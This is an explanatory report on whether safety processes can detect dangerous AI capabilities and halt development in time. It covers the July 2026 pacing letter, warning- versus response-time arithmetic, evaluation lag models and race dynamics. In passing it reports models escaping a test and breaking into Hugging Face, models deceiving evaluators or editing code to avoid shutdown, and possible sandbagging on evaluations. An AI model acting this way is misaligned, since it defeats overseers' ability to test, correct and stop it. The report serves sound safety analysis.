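# Whether AI safety processes can be ready before capabilities surge, and how fast AI development could be stopped

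## The question of timing and the terms it needs

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the United States government to help build the means of slowing AI development. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which means having AI systems do the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. They added that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and pacing means deliberately slowing their development without stopping it.

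The letter raises a question of timing. People may or may not see signs of a dangerous capability before it can do severe harm. If they do, they still have to agree on what the signs mean, choose a response and make it work, perhaps on machines that belong to someone else. Safety processes can be ready in time only if people can complete that response before the danger arrives. Evidence on how long each takes is scattered across forecasting, laboratory tests, the incidents of 2026 and the history of other technologies.

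### What the signers asked for

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gave the first day's count of signers in its headline, and the software developer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324 by 2 August. The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduced a first-evening tally of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, together about 4% of the people LinkedIn listed as working at those companies. The letter is good evidence of what senior researchers at rival firms fear, but not of what most of their colleagues think.

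The letter's one-sentence request is for the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools for pacing. The signers did not ask any company to slow down in July 2026. They also did not name any tools, the level of capability that should trigger a slowdown, or the body that would order one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing later, with a third party to support it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought this was too soft. He wanted the letter to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". In thezvi's view, Soares was right on the merits, but many of the signers would not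 have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

The White House gave its most visible answer two months later, on 29 September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary and concerned with internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The administration has also taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, and members of Congress have proposed laws that would go further. Controls inside each company still fall some way short of the request, which was for a way to slow all the companies together.

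### How developers make a frontier model, and where they can stop

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units in a network. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Training creates or changes the weights, and inference runs the model to produce answers or actions. Both use compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

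The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather and clean their data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust its weights as it makes mistakes. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Because pre-training needs so many chips, it is the stage most exposed to chip controls. A developer who stops a run at this stage does so before anyone can use the model.

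After pre-training comes post-training, in which developers train the base model further on chosen material, or reward it for good outputs, until it does what they want. This takes less compute than pre-training, and developers can repeat it on a model that already exists, so a ban on very large training runs would not prevent it. They can also train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Some researchers have tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can therefore pass some of a model's ability to other developers even while its weights stay secret.

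AI companies use many finished models internally before releasing them. Outsiders see little of this internal deployment, which is where automated AI research would happen. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A regulator that blocked only public release would not stop this internal work.

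When a company releases a model, it can keep the weights on machines it controls and sell access, which it can later cut off. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. After that, the company can't shut the model down, because other people have working copies. The best of these open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

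In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) sort the possible controls by whether they restrict training, post-training or inference. Limits on training come too late for a dangerous model that already exists, so the authorities have to reach the machines that run it. The authors consider a shutdown relatively straightforward technically while those machines are all in data centres. Once a system has spread widely across personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down, or even trace where the copies run.

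### Four scopes of halt

The narrowest halt stops one activity, such as a single test or a single use of a model. Anthropic adopted such a halt in November 2026. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

A halt can also make a single model unavailable without necessarily affecting the company's other models or its research. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype in July, after its models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nolan describes both cases.

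A wider halt covers one company's training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The widest halt would cover all frontier development everywhere, and nobody has carried one out.

How quickly AI development could stop at one of these scopes is a poor guide to how quickly it could stop at the next, because different people must agree. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky dismissed the July letter with the remark "It is their company. They could just stop." He is right about a single company, whose managers can suspend its training without asking anyone, but its rivals would carry on and gain by it. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but each company or country loses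 by slowing alone. The economist Christian Catalini asked of the international case, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that even companies within one country may need government support before they can lawfully coordinate some kinds of slowdown.

To verify a stop, a manager can send someone to look at the company's own machines, but rival states would need inspectors, or monitoring devices that both sides trust. Barnett and colleagues found that most plans for a wide halt rely on at least some tools that don't yet have a working prototype.

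A wide halt doesn't automatically include the narrow ones either. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using current, safe AI applications. Under such an agreement, if an existing model turned out to be dangerous, someone would still need a separate and much quicker way to withdraw it.

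### Warning time and response time

Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of a dangerous capability and the moment it can cause severe harm. Response time is the time people need to deal with it:

response time = time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out + time to verify

A safety process works only if warning time is longer than response time. Meeting this condition does not guarantee success, because people can act in time but stop the wrong thing. Response time starts when the warning sign first exists, so it includes a week in which nobody reads a test result. It also includes the time needed to verify that the system has stopped, because until someone checks, nobody knows whether a copy is still running.

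The numbers below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Step (invented figures, in days) | One company withdraws one model | All frontier companies stop training |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 | 20 |
| Decide | 30 | 120 |
| Carry out | 5 | 30 |
| Verify | 10 | 60 |
| Response time | 65 | 230 |

Suppose a test gives the first sign 90 days before the model could cause severe harm. The company completes its own halt with 25 days to spare, but the industry-wide stop comes 140 days late. The company's halt still gives the rest of the industry some extra time. If the next company's model is 120 days behind, the danger returns 210 days after the first sign, and the industry-wide stop is only 20 days late.

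If AI progress ran twice as fast, the warning would shrink from 90 days to 45. The company would still take 65 days to respond, so it would be 20 days late. Even an instant shutdown would save only 5 of those days. Deciding in advance would save more. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that ties stated levels of ability, called capability thresholds, to stronger safeguards or a stop. If such a policy cut the decision from 30 days to 5, the response would take 40 days and the company would finish with 5 days to spare.

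Pacing instead lengthens the warning. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level arrive within a given jurisdiction, which may be one country or many. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice, and distinguishes between limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and caps on progress in a given period.

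A company can slow AI development without halting it by moving compute from capabilities work to other uses. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company keeps its chips running but cuts the share of its compute that goes to improving capabilities from 64% to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little, and would use it to set up something more durable.

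### Three questions, and the answers people give

Some expect weaker systems to give warning by misbehaving visibly before stronger ones can do great damage. Amodei treats the July incident as such a warning. In September 2026 he worried that a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. Others fear that automated research will make the time between warning and great damage too short for ordinary oversight to catch. Leicht doubts that quarterly reports to a regulator would be enough in 2027, when a great deal could go wrong between one report and the next.

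Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Barnett and colleagues hold that the means to halt AI development must exist before anyone needs them, and that delay makes AI chips harder to track. Both could be right, since researchers may learn more from later models than from early ones, but an inspection system would still take just as long to build.

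Halting work on one model or at one company is usually thought to be something that can happen quickly if the people in charge want it. There is no agreement on whether to even try halting the whole frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants it slower. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Leicht expects alarmed politicians to act whether or not this disagreement is settled. If no better policy tool is ready by then, he thinks they will shut down a lab or two, or ban the deployment of new models.

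## Theoretical arguments and models of how much warning to expect

The argument that warning comes too late is older than AI safety. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

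*The Closing Window* (2026), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises a similar worry about AI. It examines which world events and changes in AI development would make it harder for governments to restrain AI, even if they wanted to. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the paper also proposes steps that states can take now to keep this option open. Open model weights are one example of the problem, since nobody can recall them once released.

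Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct later, which makes good forecasts less necessary. Barnett and colleagues' case for preparing a halt in advance fits this advice. The dilemma is also weaker where people can learn about a danger before a technology is widely used. Developers can test a model before any customer depends on it, though they will find only the dangers their tests can reveal.

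### Smoke, fire alarms and the OceanGate submersible

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought people would fail to act even on good evidence. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They let smoke into a room where groups of three students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later variations, a student alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

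Yudkowsky attributes this to people not wanting to look panicky, so each person stays calm and sees only other calm people. A fire alarm makes it no longer embarrassing to leave the building, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, he expected plenty of warning signs but no shared signal that would make it socially acceptable to act on them.

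One reason he gave is that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it badly. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. He also argued that people outside the leading project know even less, and that sceptics can explain away each success. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned partly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought.

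At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered. He took this as a sign that their confidence about distant dates did not rest on any worked-out model of progress.

One reader of the essay answered that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to. On this view, people can create an alarm by agreeing on a signal and practising the response. Another suggested asking researchers beforehand what would alarm them, so that they would find it harder to change their standard later. The capability thresholds in safety frameworks are an attempt at such an agreement. They don't fully solve Yudkowsky's problem, because someone must still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a developer in a hurry has reasons to treat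 the evidence as inconclusive.

The open letter of July 2026 counts against part of his argument, because its signers could evidently voice their alarm together before the end without looking foolish. But as he predicted, governments and companies still have no agreed sign that obliges them to act.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later argued that a warning sign is of little use to people who have no remedy. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its submersible had sensors to measure strain in the carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018 the director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. He refused to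 authorise crewed tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him. On 15 July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain, but the company kept diving. The hull imploded on 18 June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

OceanGate had eleven months of warning before its submersible imploded, but it had no theory of carbon-fibre hulls from which to work out which readings meant danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers are in the same position. Some models have tried to kill their operators in controlled experiments, and nobody can tell to what extent the models were role-playing.

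The OceanGate case also supports a different conclusion, that a warning sign can be useful without a known fix if someone has the authority to order a halt and keep it in force. The company did not need to understand carbon fibre to stop diving, and Lochridge had asked it to do roughly that. The objection still applies to short pauses. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, they will restart with the same sensors and no better understanding of the problem.

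### Gradual takeoff and visible failure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known argument that the world will have warning before powerful AI arrives. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is about "takeoff", the transition from AI that is useful to AI far beyond human ability. Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so he expected someone to build a slightly worse AGI first, which would already transform the economy and military power.

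Christiano tied his claim of a slow takeoff to a measurable prediction, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so the change would be easy to distinguish from an ordinary boom. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

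Gradual change can still be too quick to manage. The researcher Tom Davidson built a takeoff model for the funder Open Philanthropy, based on how much "effective compute" (chips combined with the quality of algorithms) developers need to automate all cognitive work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, his main result is that AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The post compares this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. Three years is plenty of time for one company to withdraw a model, but perhaps not for rival governments to stop development if they begin without inspectors or an agreement.

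Christiano's argument supports the narrower hope that weaker systems will fail in public, in what the field calls a warning shot, before stronger ones can do great damage. AI ability is uneven, so a model might be expert at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether anyone will catch it. The first systems to try something drastic will also tend to be the ones that most overestimate their chances, so they are likely to fail.

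The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research organisation, also expects loss of control to come in steps that people can track. IST's *Q&A* (2026) cites models that, in research settings, deceive evaluators or modify code to avoid shutdown. It adds that some of this behaviour has appeared in production systems, where people often dismiss it as a glitch.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such failures will lead to the right response. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the book's resources, they say that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Harm may stay small until a system is capable enough to succeed, even if its abilities grow smoothly. They add that a disaster caused by a weak system would encourage the wrong response. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, AI companies could say that the world quickly needed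 better AI to defend against pandemics. They cite COVID-19 as a precedent. In their view, the possibility that a laboratory leak caused the pandemic gave governments good reason to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, but that research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025.

That precedent shows only that a shock may achieve nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that the September 11 attacks led to the overthrow of a largely unrelated government in Iraq, because some American officials already wanted that and the attacks gave them the opportunity. They conclude that a warning shot helps those who have prepared a response. Someone who expects visible failures could fully agree with this.

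In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a different reason for expecting more time. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that slow human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects on society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Two of the three made this argument earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They want to use the time to make society more resilient, so that protection from AI's dangers depends less on controlling the model itself.

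Their thesis fits harms that depend on hospitals, banks or armies adopting AI. It fits less well where a system acts directly over a network, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in didn't require any institution to reorganise itself, and organisations that are slow to change are also slow to install defences.

The thesis is also a problem for Christiano's signal. If businesses take years to adopt a new capability, world output will still look normal while much stronger models are already in use inside the laboratories. Economic growth would then give late warning, and anyone who wanted earlier warning would have to test the models. Kapoor and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and plan frequent tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research.

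### How long a warning lasts under steady growth

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay explained much of this disagreement with the example of someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the one that succeeds, the expected wait is twenty more rolls. Similarly, if dangerous AI depends on a single unpredictable discovery, progress so far gives no warning that it is close, whereas if ability grows steadily towards a known level, the length of the warning can be calculated.

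Suppose a model's ability doubles every d months:

ability after t months = starting ability × 2^(t/d)

Developers set the alarm at 1/k of the dangerous level, so ability must multiply by k between the alarm and the danger. The time this takes, T, satisfies 2^(T/d) = k, which gives:

warning time = d × log₂(k)

The term log₂(k) is the number of doublings between the alarm level and the dangerous level. If the alarm goes off at a quarter of the dangerous level, k is 4 and two doublings remain. If each doubling takes four months, the warning lasts eight months.

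People learn that ability has passed the alarm level only when they next run a test. This delay shortens the warning by half the interval between tests on average, and by the whole interval if ability passes the level just after a test. The table assumes k = 4 and a test every three months.

| Doubling time | Warning if someone notices at once | Warning in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months |
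| 2 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 1 month | 2 months | None; the test comes a month after the danger |

The invented response times used earlier were 65 days for one company to withdraw a model and 230 days for the whole industry to stop training. Eight months, or about 243 days, is enough for the withdrawal and barely enough for the industry-wide stop. Four months is enough only for the withdrawal. Two months, or about 61 days, is too short for either, even with instant detection.

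Each halving of the alarm level adds only one doubling time to the warning, so developers would have to set the alarm much lower to make up for faster growth. To get back an eight-month warning when ability doubles every month, they would have to set it at 1/256 of the dangerous level. A model that weak might show nothing that most people would recognise as a danger, so the alarm would be more like the smoke in Yudkowsky's fire alarm analogy. More frequent tests help, but they can't lengthen the warning beyond d × log₂(k), the time ability takes to grow from the alarm level to the dangerous level.

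The formula also requires knowing where the dangerous level is and having a test score that rises in proportion to the ability that matters, so it takes a forecast as well as a measurement. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, presents a model of the race between AI and human oversight. EleutherAI offers it as a proof of concept for one part of an early-warning system, arguing that any such system depends on a predictive model. It does not claim to have built the system itself.

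### How far tests lag behind ability

Tests can also miss an ability that an AI system already has. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places every danger on a single scale, y, from mild to severe. At time t the AI system has a true danger level, y_t, which nobody sees directly. Evaluators run tests aimed at different levels and estimate y_t as the highest level at which any test finds the danger. The threshold y* is the level that policymakers want to detect.

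The quality of the tests enters as a sensitivity, r(y), the rate at which they detect danger around level y. The chance that the estimate is still below the threshold depends on the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. If sensitivity is constant, this becomes:

chance of having missed the crossing = e^(−r × (y_t − y*))

Right after a system crosses the threshold, the chance that evaluators miss the crossing is 100%. This chance falls as the system becomes more dangerous, because more of the tests above the threshold can then detect something. At a sensitivity of r = 0.5, for example, it is still about 61% when the system is one level above the threshold and 8% at five levels above. Evaluators with imperfect tests therefore usually detect a crossing only when the system is some way past the threshold. They also underestimate how dangerous the system is, by about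 1/r levels once it is high on the scale.

Bova and colleagues ran illustrative simulations in which danger rose one level per time step on a scale from 0 to 10. The threshold was 5 in most of them. One set of tests was four times as sensitive as the other.

| Tests | Average lag, in steps | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity throughout | 0.5 | Negligible |
| Low sensitivity throughout | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
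| High sensitivity, collapsing above level 6 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% |
| Low sensitivity, collapsing above level 6 | 1.27 | 40% |
| Either set, with the threshold moved above the collapse | About 1 | More than 80% |

The average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 when the weaker tests get worse because it covers only crossings that someone eventually detects. The weaker tests miss many crossings that they would otherwise have caught late, so these drop out of the average.

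Evaluators need good tests just above the threshold, since tests aimed only at milder dangers can't show that a system has crossed it. But if they put everything into tests for severe dangers, they can't see how danger is growing at lower levels and may relax because they detect little. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also find that delay does considerable harm, because it leaves less time to build the tests and less information about how fast danger is growing.

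Competition makes the problem worse in the simulations, because investment in new tests falls as the commercial rewards of AI rise. Nobody notices at first, because early investment produced tests for dangers that systems have not yet reached, and estimates improve for a while. Once systems outgrow those tests, the estimates fall far below the truth just past the threshold, and the chance of detecting the crossing becomes very small. Good test results in the early years could therefore be falsely reassuring.

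A lag in the tests reduces the warning in the earlier formula. If one step on the danger scale equals one doubling of ability, then:

warning time = d × (log₂(k) − lag)

If capabilities double every four months and the alarm is set at a quarter of the dangerous level, there are eight months between the two levels. Tests that lag by half a doubling leave six months of warning, while tests that lag by 1.5 doublings leave two. Reducing the lag from 1.5 doublings to half a doubling would therefore add four months, more than almost any improvement in shutdown speed could.

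The model omits false alarms and puts very different dangers on one scale. Bova and colleagues could not work out the sensitivity of real evaluations from published results, so their figures show how the model's parts fit together but do not predict actual delays. If AI systems learn to underperform on purpose, the true sensitivity of evaluations could fall even if the tests stay the same.

### Warnings in a race between companies

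Even a reliable warning may not lead to action when companies compete. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers two competing labs, each with a private early-warning system. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Each has reason to doubt the other's warnings, because a lab could exaggerate a risk to make its rival slow down.

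The labs can fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in a state after the conditions around it have changed. The labs fear losing their position in the race, so they keep the level of risk at which they would act too high to be useful, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both labs see a 20% risk of disaster and would each act at 10% if they had no competitor. If the race leads both to hold out for 50%, neither will act even if their warning systems work perfectly, and the time they take to decide has no limit.

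The paper's other result, on disclosure, is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence generally if it selects its evidence to make a warning look more severe. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. But the leading lab is likely to meet a danger first, when the others are least able to check. If a rival is four months behind and believes only what it can nearly reproduce, much of those four months may pass before it takes the warning seriously.

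These results assume that evidence is private, that safety work takes resources and that rivals have reason to be suspicious. A tester that both labs trusted would make the evidence less private. A law that required both labs to do the same safety project would reduce the fear of falling behind, but not the resources the project requires.

A safety warning can speed up a rival even when the rival fully believes it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a lab that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability only after it has verifiable evidence of one. That evidence also indicates how far the lab's research has come, and if it points to a strong enough competitive threat, the rival sometimes makes its next investment sooner. Paying labs to report dangers produces more warnings but also raises the chance that each one speeds up the rival. Adding a narrower confidential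 channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce this effect.

The two papers favour different remedies. One is to give rivals enough detail to check that a warning is honest, and the other is to withhold that detail for fear that it would accelerate development. A regulator or independent tester could receive the evidence in confidence and tell the other labs only what they must do. The labs would then have to trust that body instead of each other.

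*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a public disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" for AGI, would have little effect by itself. In the paper's model, the winner of the race takes nearly everything. A disaster raises everyone's estimate of the risk, but the pressure to deploy first hardly changes, and under some beliefs about the rival it grows. The disaster slows the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm. This result depends heavily on how much the runner-up can expect to earn. If companies could all make good profits from slower development, they would have less reason to ignore the disaster.

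Seeing what a rival is doing does not always help either. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a model of two firms that each decide when to stop. When trust is low, they always race to disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to the end are both stable outcomes. In this intermediate range, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that before stopping itself. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes self-enforcing.

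Internal deployment makes this monitoring harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag, so a firm could speed up for some time before its rivals saw the results. It also assumes that those capabilities create no risk until the lag ends. That may be too optimistic, because in the July incident OpenAI's models did their damage during a test.

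### How automated research could shorten the warning

So far the doubling time has been a fixed number, but AI that does AI research could change it. If better AI makes research faster, each improvement helps produce the next. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

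In a 2025 analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth examined whether this feedback could make progress accelerate through improvements in software alone, without an increase in the number of chips. Software here means the algorithms and methods that determine how much ability developers get from a given amount of compute.

The outcome depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Here r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, not the sensitivity of tests. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, and continues but slows if r is below 1.

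To see why, suppose AI does all the research and works twice as fast whenever its software doubles. For the next doubling of software, the total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The researchers are now twice as fast, so:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before when r is 2, the same time when r is 1, and twice as long when r is 0.5. In the table, the first doubling takes four months and the alarm is always set at a quarter of the dangerous level, so every warning lasts two doublings.

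| Value of r | First four doublings, in months | Warning if the alarm comes at the start | Warning if it comes two doublings later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 6.8 months | 3.4 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 12 months | 48 months |

When progress is accelerating, the fixed-rate formula overestimates the warning time. A company that measured a four-month doubling time and planned for eight months of warning would get less than seven. With a later alarm, it would get less than half the time it planned for. It would also have to test more often as progress sped up, or the gap between tests would take up a growing share of the time left.

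Three things could limit acceleration. Researchers need compute to run experiments, so twice as many AI researchers sharing the same chips may not do twice the work. The value of r could also fall as the easier improvements run out, in which case progress would speed up for a while and then slow down. And if people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times faster, however fast the AI does the rest.

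Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. This is evidence that AI could not fully automate research at the time of the tests, but it is much weaker evidence about the near future, because much of AI engineering has checkable results, such as whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors. AI could speed up that part of the work considerably before it could write a good paper unaided.

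How much companies put into research also affects the doubling time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each gain from arriving early but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on the share of resources that goes to research. If both cases involve the same number of doublings, each doubling takes nearly four times as long on average under the common rule, as does the warning period from a given capability level.

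Labs in Gan's model also slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings at once, since none can then get ahead. In practice, publishing would also give the findings to people who had never agreed to any limit. If only one lab in the model holds back, the race does not slow, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. By that logic, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one gives the company more time to examine its own models, but no extra warning about anyone else's.

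## Capability trends and forecasts

The warning-time formula uses a doubling time and a distance to the dangerous level. AI companies and outside evaluators publish several measures that anyone can use to estimate a doubling time, but the estimate helps only if capabilities don't jump ahead of the trend. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how often such jumps happen and whether anyone could have predicted them.

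### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. The version with 13 billion weights then scored well above chance. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion weights. A forecast extrapolated from the smaller models' scores would have missed both jumps.

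A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo examined how much of this came from the scoring. They traced more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, to two scoring rules that give either full marks or nothing. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also made ordinary image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

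A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all ten right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right with probability p, then:

chance of completing the task = p¹⁰

| Model generation (invented) | Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
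| 3 | 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Accuracy per step rises by nine or ten points with each generation. The score for the whole task rises by less than three points over the first three generations, then by 55 points between the last two. Given 100 such tasks, the first-generation model would most likely complete none, and the second would quite possibly complete none either, although it is six times as likely to succeed on each one.

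The jump is still real when the whole task has to succeed. A cyberattack that needs ten successful steps fails if any step fails, so as a model improves at each step, a defender would see almost no successful attacks and then a great many. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a better measure can often reveal that such a jump is approaching, but they didn't show that the jump doesn't matter. Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains.

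Accuracy per step can also mislead forecasters. If the third-generation model learns to notice a failed step and retry it once, its effective accuracy per step rises from 70% to 91%, and its chance of finishing the task rises from 2.8% to 39%. A forecaster tracking accuracy on first attempts would miss this jump, because that accuracy is still 70%.

### Predicting a jump in advance

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early example of successful prediction. Before training finished, the company forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, using models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast what share of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. The report says some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models had been doing worse than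 smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

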